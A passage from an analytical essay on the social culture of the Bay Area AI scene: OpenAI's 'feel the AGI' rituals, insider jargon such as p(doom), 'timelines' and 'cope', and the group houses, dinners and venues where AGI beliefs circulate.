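The sociologist Randall Collins explains how episodes like these could strengthen a group's convictions. In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), he treats any encounter that meets four conditions as a ritual, so a concert or a good dinner party can qualify as well as a church service. People must be in the same place, close enough to pick up each other's voices and movements, with some boundary that shows who is taking part. They must also pay attention to the same thing, knowing that the others are doing so too, and share a mood. The shared attention and mood then strengthen each other. A football crowd watching a penalty kick grows tenser because everyone can hear how tense everyone else is, and chanting in time increases the effect.

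If the ritual works, people gain a sense of belonging and what Collins calls emotional energy, roughly confidence and drive. They attach the feeling to whatever they were focusing on, such as a flag, a scarf or a phrase. They can later use this symbol to revive the feeling when alone, or pass it on in conversation, and they resent people who mock it. The feeling fades unless the group meets again. When a ritual fails, people who were bored or just going along with it leave with less energy than they brought.

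OpenAI's party, retreat and tabletop speeches easily meet the condition of physical presence, since they brought colleagues together in person. Only leaders attended the retreat. The shared focus is nearly as clear, because people who chant together say the same words and everyone looks at a burning effigy.

There is much less evidence of a shared mood. An employee might chant at a party out of conviction, for fun, or because the chief scientist is watching, and the published accounts don't include the reason. One newcomer at the bunker meeting clearly did not share Sutskever's mood, because he interrupted to ask what Sutskever was talking about. The same researcher told Hao that "a group of people", Sutskever among them, believed AGI would bring about a literal rapture, which suggests he didn't consider himself part of that group. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Hao recalls interviewing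 others whose voices shook with the strength of their belief in AGI. But a one-to-one interview can't show whether the gatherings produced that feeling or people already had it when they arrived.

The phrase became a symbol at OpenAI. According to Hao and Warzel, staff made a "feel the AGI" emoji for Slack, the company's chat system, so anyone could add the slogan to a message long after the party.

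An older object from OpenAI fits Collins's description even better. In February 2018, according to Achiam's testimony in The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), Musk told a meeting of roughly 50 to 60 employees that he was leaving. Achiam, then a few months into the job, told him that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Two colleagues, one of them Amodei, later gave Achiam a small golden sculpture of a donkey's hindquarters inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". The judge said "I don't want it" when OpenAI's lawyer offered the sculpture as evidence eight years later, according to ifanr's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

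The trophy preserved the feeling of one meeting for eight years, as Collins would predict. It also honored a junior employee for arguing with a powerful man about AGI. The group could therefore use its symbols to reward dissent, at least when the target was leaving.

Even a ritual that met every condition would explain why people care about AGI better than why they expect it by 2030. For the ritual to affect their forecasts, employees would have to treat the excitement in the room as evidence about the technology, or keep quiet about their doubts until the doubts faded. Both are plausible, but showing that either happens would require forecasts from the same people before and after such events, compared with forecasts from colleagues who stayed away. Nobody has published such data.

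Sutskever's influence over his colleagues seems to have had limits. In November 2023, after he and other board members fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and Sutskever gave way. The staff who turned against him included people who had chanted with him less than a year earlier. The company's future was at stake, and Hao reports that some employees also feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions.

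### How the phrase spread

Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, used the slogan as a rebuke. When he resigned in May 2024, he ended a series of posts on X by telling OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas their work called for, as Fortune (2024) reported. His point was that people who really believed AGI was coming would take more care over safety. He evidently thought many of his colleagues did not believe it strongly enough, which suggests that belief in AGI was not uniform within the company.

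In February 2025, Altman used the slogan to describe GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not yet released. He wrote on X that trying it had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he expected. When the model came out later that month, he warned that it would not crush benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The slogan now referred to an impression that benchmarks did not capture. Such an impression can be accurate, since benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful. But Altman was selling the model, and readers without access to it could not check the impression for themselves.

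A few weeks later the phrase reached a national audience when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2025) wrote in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* that people in San Francisco talk about "feeling the A.G.I." The column's web address, as cited in a footnote to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, contains the words "why I'm feeling the AGI". Roose expected one or more companies to *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He also expected people to argue about whether it counted, and thought the argument mostly wouldn't matter. This forecast is more cautious than the slogan suggests, because a company can claim to have built AGI whether or not it has.

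His fellow columnist Ezra Klein had written shortly before that "person after person" from the labs and government was telling him AGI was about to arrive. They expected it within two to three years. Columbia Journalism Review (2025) responded with an interview about both pieces, billed as "decoding the AI hype cycle". Klein was relaying what insiders told him, so the expectation shared by the two columns did not necessarily come from independent judgments.

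People outside the labs also use the phrase as a joke. In one online discussion, a commenter explained that someone in Silicon Valley was probably not in it for the money but was "feelin' the AGI", in Sutskever's "immortal words". The commenter was teasing but also seriously describing the person's motives. This double use probably helped the slogan spread. Believers can say it with a smile, without making clear how much they mean it, and skeptics can repeat it without agreeing. The number of people who say it is therefore a poor measure of how many expect AGI soon.

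### Religion, conspiracy theory or company culture

The chants, bonfire and talk of a rapture are easy to compare to religion. When Altman was fired, The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described the faith as having "many popes". In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes the people who most fear AGI as warning of hellfire and those who most want it as promising heaven. She argues that both groups treat its arrival as increasingly certain, discuss it "with a religious ferocity", and claim the moral authority to control it.

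In MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory", and perhaps the most consequential one of our time. An extract, *Are you feeling it?*, cites philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor's point that computers and the internet already existed when people were told they were the future, but AGI doesn't exist. Heaven also interviewed Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes Cohen as finding "forms of magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI. Cohen's remark is about the public, and lab engineers may think about AGI quite differently.

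Vallor's distinction is correct but doesn't prove much. Nobody had landed on the moon either when President Kennedy set that goal in 1961. Most conspiracy theories also allege a secret plot, whereas the labs advertise what they are trying to do. The comparison is more convincing when applied to the vagueness of the term "AGI". OpenAI's charter defines it one way, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft set the test at $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Believers who can redefine AGI whenever a predicted date passes never have to admit a mistake, and doomsday groups have often saved their prophecies this way. The comparison fits these believers much better than it fits forecasters who commit to a published definition and a probability for each year.

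The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees commercial motives in what others describe as faith. In its view, ChatGPT served as proof that big, unexpected advances were "just around the corner". A company seeking investment benefits when people believe this. The commercial and religious readings can both be partly right, since a sincere employee and a calculating executive could both use the slogan.

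Many of these practices are also common in business. Walmart employees have long chanted the company's name letter by letter, and IBM employees sang from a company songbook in the 1930s. Neither practice was generally seen as religious. Hao accepts that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission, though she tells Big Think that OpenAI took it further. Compared with these corporate rituals, a chant at a holiday party is unremarkable, and the effigy is an unusual team-building exercise.

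Unlike Walmart's morning cheer, "Feel the AGI" implies a prediction, that AGI is near enough to feel. That prediction can turn out to be wrong, however ordinary the party was, so chanting the slogan can leave people with a false belief about the world.

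## AGI-pilled, p(doom) and cope: how shared words mark who belongs

Though most people in the San Francisco AI scene never heard Sutskever lead a chant, they take part in its culture by asking each other about their timelines, comparing estimates of p(doom), and calling people AGI-pilled, doomers or normies. Much of this vocabulary is ordinary shorthand, but some terms have built-in assumptions about AGI that newcomers may pick up along with the words.

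### AGI-pilled

Someone is AGI-pilled if they are convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change almost everything. The suffix comes from *The Matrix*, a 1999 film whose hero can swallow a blue pill and keep his illusions or a red pill and learn the truth. *So many ways to be -pilled*, a newsletter post, traces the metaphor from the film to the men's rights movement, the extremist right and finally general use. By 2021 people were claiming to be pilled on Kansas, red sauce and cats sitting in gardens. It is unclear who first applied the suffix to AGI.

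Dictionary.com's entry *red pill* defines the verb as making someone aware of an "unpleasant but supposedly true and important idea." Taken literally, people who call themselves AGI-pilled are claiming to have recognized a fact that others haven't. But people who are pilled on Kansas don't mean that, and skeptics use the word too. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, described many guests at the 2025 Curve conference as AGI-pilled and said in the same article that he didn't think human-level AI was very close. "How Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled" is a heading in *Are you feeling it?*, the extract from Heaven's essay likening AGI to a conspiracy theory.

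When Jasmine Sun began studying the scene, she asked friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know." In her essay *agi (disambiguation)*, she writes that the AGI-pilled believe machines will soon surpass people cognitively, but that specific milestones matter less to them than "a feeling of existential weight." If she is right, two people can both be AGI-pilled while expecting different events in different decades.

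### "What are your timelines?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to the Rationalist community, says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "insane made-up 'AI timelines'" at parties. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint in full. If his memory is accurate, the habit goes back to the 2000s, long before capable chatbots existed.

Anyone who asks "what are your timelines?" is asking when AGI will arrive and taking for granted that it will, which linguists call a presupposition. Someone who doubts AGI will come at all can answer "never", but only by challenging the question, which is an awkward way to start a conversation with a stranger. Naming a late year such as 2060 is easier, but it makes them sound like someone who expects AGI a bit later than everyone else.

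Presuppositions can change what people believe. In an experiment published by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in 1975, students watched a film of a car accident, and some of them had to say how fast a car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17% of those students remembered seeing one, compared with 3% of the others. But the students had no reason to think about the barn, whereas people in the scene have usually thought a lot about AGI. The effect is therefore more likely to matter for newcomers than for lab researchers.

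The idea that AGI will eventually arrive is not very controversial among specialists, and hardly any of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it was impossible. It is more doubtful that AGI will be a single event with a date. Sun, like Roose, expects that someone will claim to have built AGI and others will dispute it, and she thinks the outside world will look much as it did the day before. Yet she ends her essay by asking readers for their timelines, which shows how natural the question has become even for someone who rejects its premise.

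A better question would be "What chance do you give AGI, defined this way, of arriving by 2035?", because zero would be an ordinary answer. The LEAP survey came close to this by first asking whether AGI would arrive before 2100 and then asking when. Other phrases in the scene carry the same assumption as the timelines question. People who worry about joining the "permanent underclass", for example, already expect AI to make most labor worthless.

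### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of event A. One of the earliest known uses was a hostile comment in 2010 by Tim Tyler, a programmer who had been using the term on LessWrong since about 2009. He advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult an organization that wanted their dollars to save the world. Other users voted the comment down.

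Safety researchers were using the term p(doom) seriously by 2021, and it spread much further after ChatGPT's release. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), asking people for their p(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has put hers at about 15%.

Every p(doom) is a number between 0 and 100%, so people can compare theirs with anyone else's, and the number easily becomes a sign of which group someone belongs to. Yudkowsky thinks p(doom) now functions as "some sort of weird astrological sign." Someone who replied to him complained that people with a high p(doom) often advise ignoring those with a low one, and vice versa. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give an interviewer a number because he thinks the custom of asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more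 important than they are.

The comparison is also less meaningful than it looks, because people mean different events by "doom". Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) points out that it can refer to AI killing everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or shortly after someone builds AGI. Some people include a future in which humans survive but lose power, and *Varieties of Doom* even includes one in which humanity misses out on immortality among the stars. One person's answer can change a great deal with the definition. In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, but the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%.

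Two people can even give the same number for the same event, and so seem to agree, while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose that only AGI can cause doom. A person's p(doom) by 2100 is then their probability of AGI by 2100 multiplied by their probability of doom if AGI arrives. An engineer who is certain that AGI is coming, and gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, has a p(doom) of 10%. So does a skeptic who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does.

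People can also seem to disagree about p(doom) when they expect the same outcome. A reader of King's post imagined Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, arguing with Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think humans will very probably lose power to AI and will probably survive. Their numbers differ because Alice counts the loss of power as doom and Bob doesn't.

Another criticism is that the term encourages fatalism. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports that the scientist Michael Nielsen thinks people in the AI industry treat the probability as fixed, regardless of their own choices. Yudkowsky similarly wants probabilities that depend on what people do. A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving one probability with an international treaty and another without one.

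By the fall of 2026, p(doom) had reached general news. In October, Marketplace said that AI insiders were sharing "alarmingly high p(doom) figures" and explained the term as the probability that AI kills us all. Many insiders mean something broader. When Dario Amodei gave a figure of 25% in 2025, he meant the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not include everyone dying. The public may therefore hear a more frightening claim than the speaker intended.

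### Cope

Calling a view "cope" dismisses it as a comfort to the person who holds it. The word comes from the psychological term "coping mechanism" and was common internet slang before people applied it to AI. Believers in the scene typically use it when someone says that AI progress will stall or that their own profession is safe. A skeptic can just as well say that hopes of a superhuman AI curing death are cope for people who are afraid of dying.

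Someone who calls an argument cope assumes that it is wrong and explains why the other person wants to believe it. C. S. Lewis named this move "Bulverism" in the 1940s, after a fictional boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers that he can win arguments without refuting anyone. The move is effective because it is hard to answer. If a programmer denies that he is worried about his job, others can dismiss the denial as more cope.

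The accusation of "cope" is often partly true. People do believe comforting things, and a programmer with a mortgage has a strong motive to believe that AI will never replace programmers. That motive is a good reason to check his argument with extra care, but treating it as proof that the argument fails is the genetic fallacy.

### Doomer, decel, normie and situational awareness

"Doomer" was used for pessimists about oil and the climate before it was used for people who fear AI. Accelerationists now apply it to almost anyone who wants to slow AI down or regulate it, and Sun told Qureshi that it has been an extremely effective insult in Washington. Being a doomer is also very low status in Silicon Valley. The label makes a judgment about one technology sound like a gloomy temperament, though many of the people it describes are optimistic about other technologies.

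It also makes them sound resigned, which they often aren't. Elliot Callender, the protester at the picnic between OpenAI and Anthropic, told Marketplace that he had decided to spend the rest of his life trying to make AI "not kill everyone." The picnic's organizer, Dony Christie, preferred to compare himself to a night watchman.

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and rhymes with "incel". It is an insult used by effective accelerationists, or e/accs, an online movement whose name is a play on effective altruism. The word suggests that AI can develop in only one direction and people can choose only the speed, so it poorly describes someone who wants more AI in medicine but a halt to superintelligence.

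Calling someone a decel also implies that AI is advancing quickly. A person who thinks AGI is decades away therefore doesn't naturally fit either side of this argument, and insiders may take them for a normie.

"Normie" is older internet slang for a conventional person. In the scene it means someone outside AI circles who hasn't followed the debate, and people use it with affection, envy or contempt. The word implies that outsiders would be more concerned or excited if they paid attention. That is sometimes right, since even many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But an outsider may have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

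The most flattering term is "situational awareness", which began as an aviation and military phrase for understanding your surroundings. AI researchers also use it for a model's ability to recognize that it is a model, and perhaps that it is being tested. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it the title of a long essay predicting AGI by about 2027. People who use the term in his sense treat the approach of AGI as something they can observe, so they think anyone who doesn't expect it soon hasn't been paying attention.

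### An invented conversation

The following conversation is invented. Maya, who works at a lab, meets Tom at a party in San Francisco. Tom runs databases for a hospital in another state and is visiting a friend.

Maya opens by asking Tom, "What are your timelines?", assuming that he expects AGI and has a date in mind. Tom asks, "For what?" His question is sensible because definitions differ so much, but she can tell from it that he is new. "AGI," she says. "I'm at 2029." She doesn't say what she means by AGI, and "I'm at" suggests that Tom must have a date too.

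Tom says he doubts AGI will come that soon, because the AI he uses at work still makes mistakes he has to catch. His argument isn't very strong, since a few more years of progress might remove the mistakes. Maya could tell him how quickly error rates have been falling, but she smiles and says, "That sounds like cope." They are now discussing Tom's feelings about his job instead of the AI's mistakes.

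Tom tries a term he knows from the radio and asks Maya for her p(doom). "Twenty percent," she says. "Same," says Tom. They seem to agree for the first time, but Maya means the chance that AI will take control from humans sometime this century, while Tom means the chance that it will kill everyone.

Neither of them has learned much about AI. Tom has learned that people here have a predicted date for AGI, and he may have one ready if he goes to another party. He might say 2035 because it sounds moderate, and come to believe it after repeating it a few times. Or he might read up on the subject, which would be much better. How often either happens at real parties is unknown.

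### Cheap and costly signals

Economists and biologists distinguish signals that anyone can send, such as saying "I have short timelines," from "costly signals," which require too great a sacrifice for most people to fake. Matthew Khoriaty, another guest at the picnic, sent the costly kind. He turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year, Marketplace reports, and took a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit for a third of the pay.

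Few people would do that if they didn't think AI was dangerous, so his choice is better evidence of sincerity than any p(doom) he could quote. It doesn't show that he is right, and it is stronger evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is than of when he expects AGI. His sacrifice may also be smaller than the pay cut if he enjoys the work or expects it to lead to a good career.

Jargon can help tell insiders from outsiders because anyone can say it, but it is hard to say correctly. Sun and King both describe parts of the scene's vocabulary as a shibboleth. The term comes from the Book of Judges, where soldiers from Gilead made fugitives say the word at a river crossing and recognized those from Ephraim because they pronounced it "sibboleth".

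Outsiders to the AI scene can reveal themselves by quoting a p(doom) without a time frame, or by calling someone a doomer for predicting that AI will stall. Even regulars misunderstand some terms. A commenter on King's post objected that a loss of human power without extinction isn't what "existential" means. Others replied that "existential risk" is a term of art, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk to humanity's long-term potential, so people could survive an existential catastrophe.

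Quartz's *The alt-right is creating its own dialect. Here's the dictionary* describes a similar effect in a very different group. Using the group's slang signals a shared point of view, and as the slang becomes more obscure, outsiders are less likely to engage with the group or understand it. In the AI scene, however, fluency is better evidence of familiarity than of belief. Lee, for example, speaks the language without being AGI-pilled. Insiders may also wrongly assume that people who use the terms clumsily haven't thought carefully. A labor economist who has never heard of p(doom) may know more than they do about how quickly companies adopt new machines.

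### The case for the jargon, and the skeptics' own labels

Every technical field has its own words, mostly to save time. Sun argues that treating AGI as all-or-nothing is misleading, but expects to keep saying "building AGI" because it is good shorthand. "Timelines" likewise replaces a long sentence about probabilities and years, and people who already agree on its definition lose nothing by using it.

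Numbers also reveal disagreements that ordinary language hides. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that "I'm optimistic" can mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Even if the term is vague, a gap that large explains much of why they want different policies.

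Yudkowsky would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction, but this question contains an assumption too, because it treats extinction as the default unless the person answering thinks to say "nothing". Commenters also wondered whose policy he meant and how certain the prevention had to be.

People can also check stated probabilities later. If someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, the forecast did badly, whereas the claim that AGI is "coming fast" is too vague to check in this way. A p(doom) is harder to check than an arrival date because few people would survive the catastrophe to check it, and a year without one is compatible with almost any estimate.

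Skeptics have dismissive words of their own. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. The paper made a substantive claim about how the models work, but people can also use the phrase to avoid looking at what newer models do. According to Qureshi's summary of her interview with Sun, policymakers in Washington saw AI as stochastic parrots when Sun visited in February 2026, but were scrambling for a response by Sun's March visit because their constituents were worried.

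Calling a claim "hype", much like calling it "cope", attributes it to the speaker's motives, in this case a wish to sell something. The AI Now Institute likewise writes of "AI boosters" and "fearmongering". In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres went further and traced the pursuit of AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, as Globaia recounts. Their acronym for these ideologies, TESCREAL, has become a label for people who hold them. This history may be accurate and may help explain why people want to build AGI, but it doesn't show whether they will succeed by 2030.

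Critics have a word, "critihype", for when other critics take the industry's claims too seriously. Sun thinks many critics are so afraid of doing this that they have stopped doing their job of anticipating how AI may change society.

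## Group houses, dinners and parties

Much of the talk about timelines and p(doom) takes place in people's homes. Many founders, engineers and safety researchers in the Bay Area share large houses, and others meet at weekly dinners. People share houses partly because rents are high and partly because of a local taste for communal life that has little to do with AI. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* connects that taste to tech offices with free meals and nap pods, and to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert whose visitors came home wanting to live that way all year. Living together may help keep a belief in AGI alive, even though people did not start doing it for that reason.

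### How a shared house could sustain a belief

When a much-awaited model disappoints, an engineer who lives with her colleagues hears the office's explanation again over dinner and can easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. If she lived with people outside the industry, she might hear instead that the whole thing was oversold.

Disagreeing with people at home can also be uncomfortable. In 1950 the psychologists Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back published a study of MIT's housing for married students. In one part of the project, close neighbors tended to share an attitude toward the tenants' organization, and those who disagreed with their neighbors had fewer friends among them. The students had little choice about which group of homes they lived in, so selection can't easily explain this pattern. Housemates in the AI scene usually choose each other, so those who all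 predict AGI in 2028 may have agreed before they moved in.

Home and work can overlap almost completely. When Katja Grace, now the lead researcher at AI Impacts, first visited San Francisco on vacation in 2008, the acquaintance who met her at the airport tried to convince her that AI was the gravest threat to humanity. She wasn't sure, but thought it deserved a few weeks' attention. She ended up living in a group house with people close to Yudkowsky's research institute. In 2014 she founded AI Impacts with Paul Christiano, then her boyfriend, and two of their six housemates were among its early employees.

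Social influence clearly played a part in this, since Grace got the subject from an acquaintance and has said she started AI Impacts because everyone she knew seemed worried. But she wanted to find out whether they were right to worry, and her group went on to run the large survey of AI researchers whose 50% date of 2042 is much later than the dates common in the scene. A household of worried people therefore helped produce one of the better checks on their circle's views.

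### AGI House and other hacker houses

The houses that get the most press attention cater to start-up founders. *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side*, a New York Times investigation published in September 2026, identified at least ten "hacker houses" in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. It drew on police reports, court records and interviews with more than 20 people in the AI industry. A room can cost $10,000 a month, and some houses have waiting lists of more than 40 people for each room. Many residents are founders or work as engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

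AGI House, the best-known group house, is an eight-bedroom mansion beside a golf course in Hillsborough, a wealthy town south of San Francisco. Its founder, the former Google researcher Jeremy Nixon, wanted 20 AI hackers to live there together for three months, according to *AI Community Linked to Disturbing Culture of Sexual Assault* (Landymore, 2026). He first called it NeoGenesis. It became AGI House only after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, when the idea of AGI was already fashionable, so the name isn't evidence that living there makes people believe in AGI.

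If all ten houses held as many people as Nixon had in mind, they would have about 200 residents at a time, a small part of the Bay Area's AI workforce. Stays can be short. Sofie Bukovska, who works at an AI film company, lived at AGI House for a few months and told The Times that it quickly helped her career. She met AI executives and the musician Grimes, whom she probably wouldn't have met otherwise.

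Residents pay mainly for such introductions, according to Xataka's *Hay una mansión en Silicon Valley donde la élite de la IA*. Visitors to the houses have included Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins have sponsored events. Rocky Yu, who has managed AGI House since 2023, is a venture capitalist, and the house is connected to an investment fund. OpenAI's Sam Altman has advised the Residency, which aims to become a global network of similar houses.

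A founder who thinks AGI is 40 years away has some reason not to say so in a group house, since the people he eats breakfast with may be able to fund him or introduce him to someone who can. But he has as much use for those introductions as a believer does, so a house that attracts people with its contacts could fill up with residents who talk about AGI without expecting it soon.

The police in Hillsborough have logged 37 incidents at AGI House since 2022, at least 17 of them involving complaints about large parties and events. In another, a woman told the police that a male resident had pressured her to have sex and that she had climbed over a gate to escape. Landymore also reports that the police are still investigating a rape allegation against a former resident of another house, Genesis. Xataka stresses that the incidents are complaints and police visits, not convictions.

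The allegations are relevant to belief in imminent AGI only because they draw attention to how much residents and guests can depend on a host. Someone whose host controls their room and much of their access to investors could lose both by making even a serious complaint. A person who keeps quiet about mistreatment for that reason is unlikely to risk the host's goodwill by disputing a forecast. However, none of the reported incidents involved anyone losing a room or an invitation because of their AGI timelines.

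### Dinners in Berkeley

The dinners for people worried about AI are quieter. By late 2023 Grace was living alone in West Berkeley, where her dinner parties had become a meeting point for AI safety researchers and people curious about their ideas. A magazine writer who attended several found the guests courteous, argumentative and willing to reconsider basic assumptions.

At one dinner, the cryptographer Paul Crowley summed up the case for worry by saying that people are building machines that might become much smarter than humans, and that this seems dangerous. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether intelligence is dangerous in itself. Grace pointed out that elephants are intelligent and mice live alongside them perfectly well. Michael Nielsen, the scientist who criticizes p(doom) as fatalistic, added that rabbits are cleverer than myxomatosis, the disease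 that kills them. Crowley put his p(doom) well above 80%, while Grace would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%.

There was no visible conformity at this dinner. The host helped a doubter make his point, and the guests did not settle on a shared number. Rosenberg's institute later published the LEAP survey, whose experts put AGI at 2050 if it arrives this century, so one guest's work gives skeptics some of their best material. However, the guests may have been more open to disagreement than usual because a journalist was present. They were also arguing about how dangerous AI is, so it is unclear how much they disagreed about when AGI will arrive. And all of them thought the subject was worth an evening, since people who find it silly tend not to come.

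People can see each other several times a week without living together. *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) lists a taco night, Thursday dinners near the university in Berkeley, a monthly meetup in San Francisco and an occasional Sunday brunch at a Thai temple. The list is good evidence of frequent contact, but it doesn't show whether people talk about AGI or about everyday subjects such as apartments and board games.

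### Lighthaven

One of the listed groups, which reads Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, meets at Lighthaven, a seven-building campus in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, renovated the site and rents it out for events. It has offices, gardens, a gym and more than 30 bedrooms, so people at a retreat can argue until midnight and resume at breakfast. According to the announcement *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone's staff and many of its collaborators work there every day, and Lightcone hopes the campus will become the center of a "bustling community" that improves humanity's future.

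Since 2023 Lighthaven has hosted the MATS training program, the Manifest conference and the LessOnline gathering. LessWrong describes it as "key in-person infrastructure" for the rationality and AI safety communities. That description comes from the owner, but the scale of the events supports it. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programs and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees.

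Lightcone also worked on the website for *AI 2027* and built the one for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A newcomer could read *AI 2027* online, find people discussing it on LessWrong and then hear about it from a stranger at Lighthaven. It would feel like meeting the same idea in three separate places, though one small organization had helped run them all. Lightcone is open about its role and names these projects when it asks for donations.

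Lightcone rents the venue to people who don't share its views. In a comment on the announcement, a staff member said they were mostly happy to trade with anyone "regardless of worldview," and that agreement matters mainly in deciding which events to subsidize. Retreats and conferences cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with large discounts or free use for groups that Lightcone thinks make the world better, so groups that share its concerns can more easily afford to meet there. Opponents can still pay, and Altman has spoken at an event on the campus, though at least one critic in the community thought Lightcone should not have hosted it.

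### Gatherings of people who disagree

People with opposite views of AI often attend the same events. In August 2023 the Neighborhood, a shared-living space in San Francisco where doomers and accelerationists came to argue, held a private screening of *Oppenheimer*. Nielsen spoke before the film about the moral choices open to people who build dangerous technology. That November, leaders of the e/acc movement threw a party for 300 people in a downtown nightclub. Grimes, the DJ, told the crowd that she disagreed with the party's message and wanted more safety in AI, then played a house beat while the crowd danced.

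For Gazetteer SF's *In between gods, looking for work*, the reporter Cydney Hayes attended an "AI salon" at The Commons, a members' club in the Hayes Valley neighborhood. The roughly 50 guests chose discussion groups on topics including AI safety, e/acc, AI romance and art. Almost no one in her group was wholeheartedly enthusiastic about AI, and most people she met were worried about loneliness, purpose and extinction. She had expected to find radical accelerationists, and her account is more credible because it contradicts that expectation.

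Nearly all the guests were under 30, and on average they had moved to San Francisco a few months earlier. Newcomers who know few people might be especially open to the views of the first group that welcomes them. At a happy hour a few days later, Hayes met a 25-year-old who had moved to the city in January and thought the singularity, his term for AI suddenly outpacing human intelligence, could come within weeks. But she also heard repeatedly that it was hard to make friends at The Commons, and when she visited, most members were on their laptops with headphones on. Members talk to each other so little that the club can't have much influence on what they think.

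One of the salon's organizers, Cecilia Callas, was frightened of AI before she joined the scene. She was working in marketing in London when people at a yoga retreat in Bali told her how powerful AI would become, and she moved back to San Francisco to face what scared her. Hers is a single case, but it suggests that some people bring their concern about AI to the scene rather than acquiring it there.

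Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor," an AI to take over from people. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, opposed the idea and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Guests at the October 2026 picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed openly with one another, as do attendees of the Curve conference.

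Most of these arguments, though, were about whether powerful AI would be good, and people on both sides often assume that it is close. A bystander may leave more convinced that it is close because even opponents agree on it. To test the assumption, a gathering would need guests who think AGI is decades away and are willing to explain why. Hosts do sometimes invite people who question basic premises, as Rosenberg's presence at Grace's table shows.

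### The parodies and the limits of scene journalism

People in the scene have criticized how reporters cover it. In Scott Alexander's parody "Every Magazine Piece On The SF AI Scene," excerpted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 434*, a reporter visits a group house, where a resident begs him to tell readers the exact arguments for thinking that AI could kill everyone. The reporter instead describes the man's bottled water and explains what a refrigerator is for. In *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”*, the blogger davekasten complains that journalists who check facts poorly have made Lighthaven the subject of conspiracy theories.

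Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in getting reporters to cover the arguments. But he is right that describing someone's refrigerator doesn't help readers judge whether AGI is near. This criticism doesn't apply to the Times's investigation, because police reports are a sound basis for a story about police incidents. The investigation didn't assess whether the residents' forecasts are reasonable, and it would be a mistake to use it to judge them.

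Alexander also makes fun of the scene in a long series of Astral Codex Ten stories about fictional Bay Area house parties. In *Press Any Key For Bay Area House Party*, Mark Zuckerberg grabs a passerby and offers him $5 million to build superintelligence. When the man protests that he knows nothing about AI, the offer rises to $50 million to learn. A guest in *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party* left AI for a mining company in Idaho to escape the industry's cliques, but found that geologists have their own cliques and shibboleths. The stories are too exaggerated to be evidence of how people behave at real parties, but they suggest that at least some insiders recognize the social pressures around them. The joke about geologists is also a fair reminder that cliquishness is not peculiar to AI.

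Reporters also have good reason to pick the most colorful houses. According to Xataka, AGI House threw a party with a replica of the Eiffel Tower and horse-drawn carriages, and women dressed as mermaids swam in the pool at another Hillsborough mansion. An engineer who drives home to her family in the suburbs and rarely mentions AGI gives reporters much less to write about. There may be many more people like her, but nobody has published a count of how much of the scene lives in group houses or regularly attends these parties.

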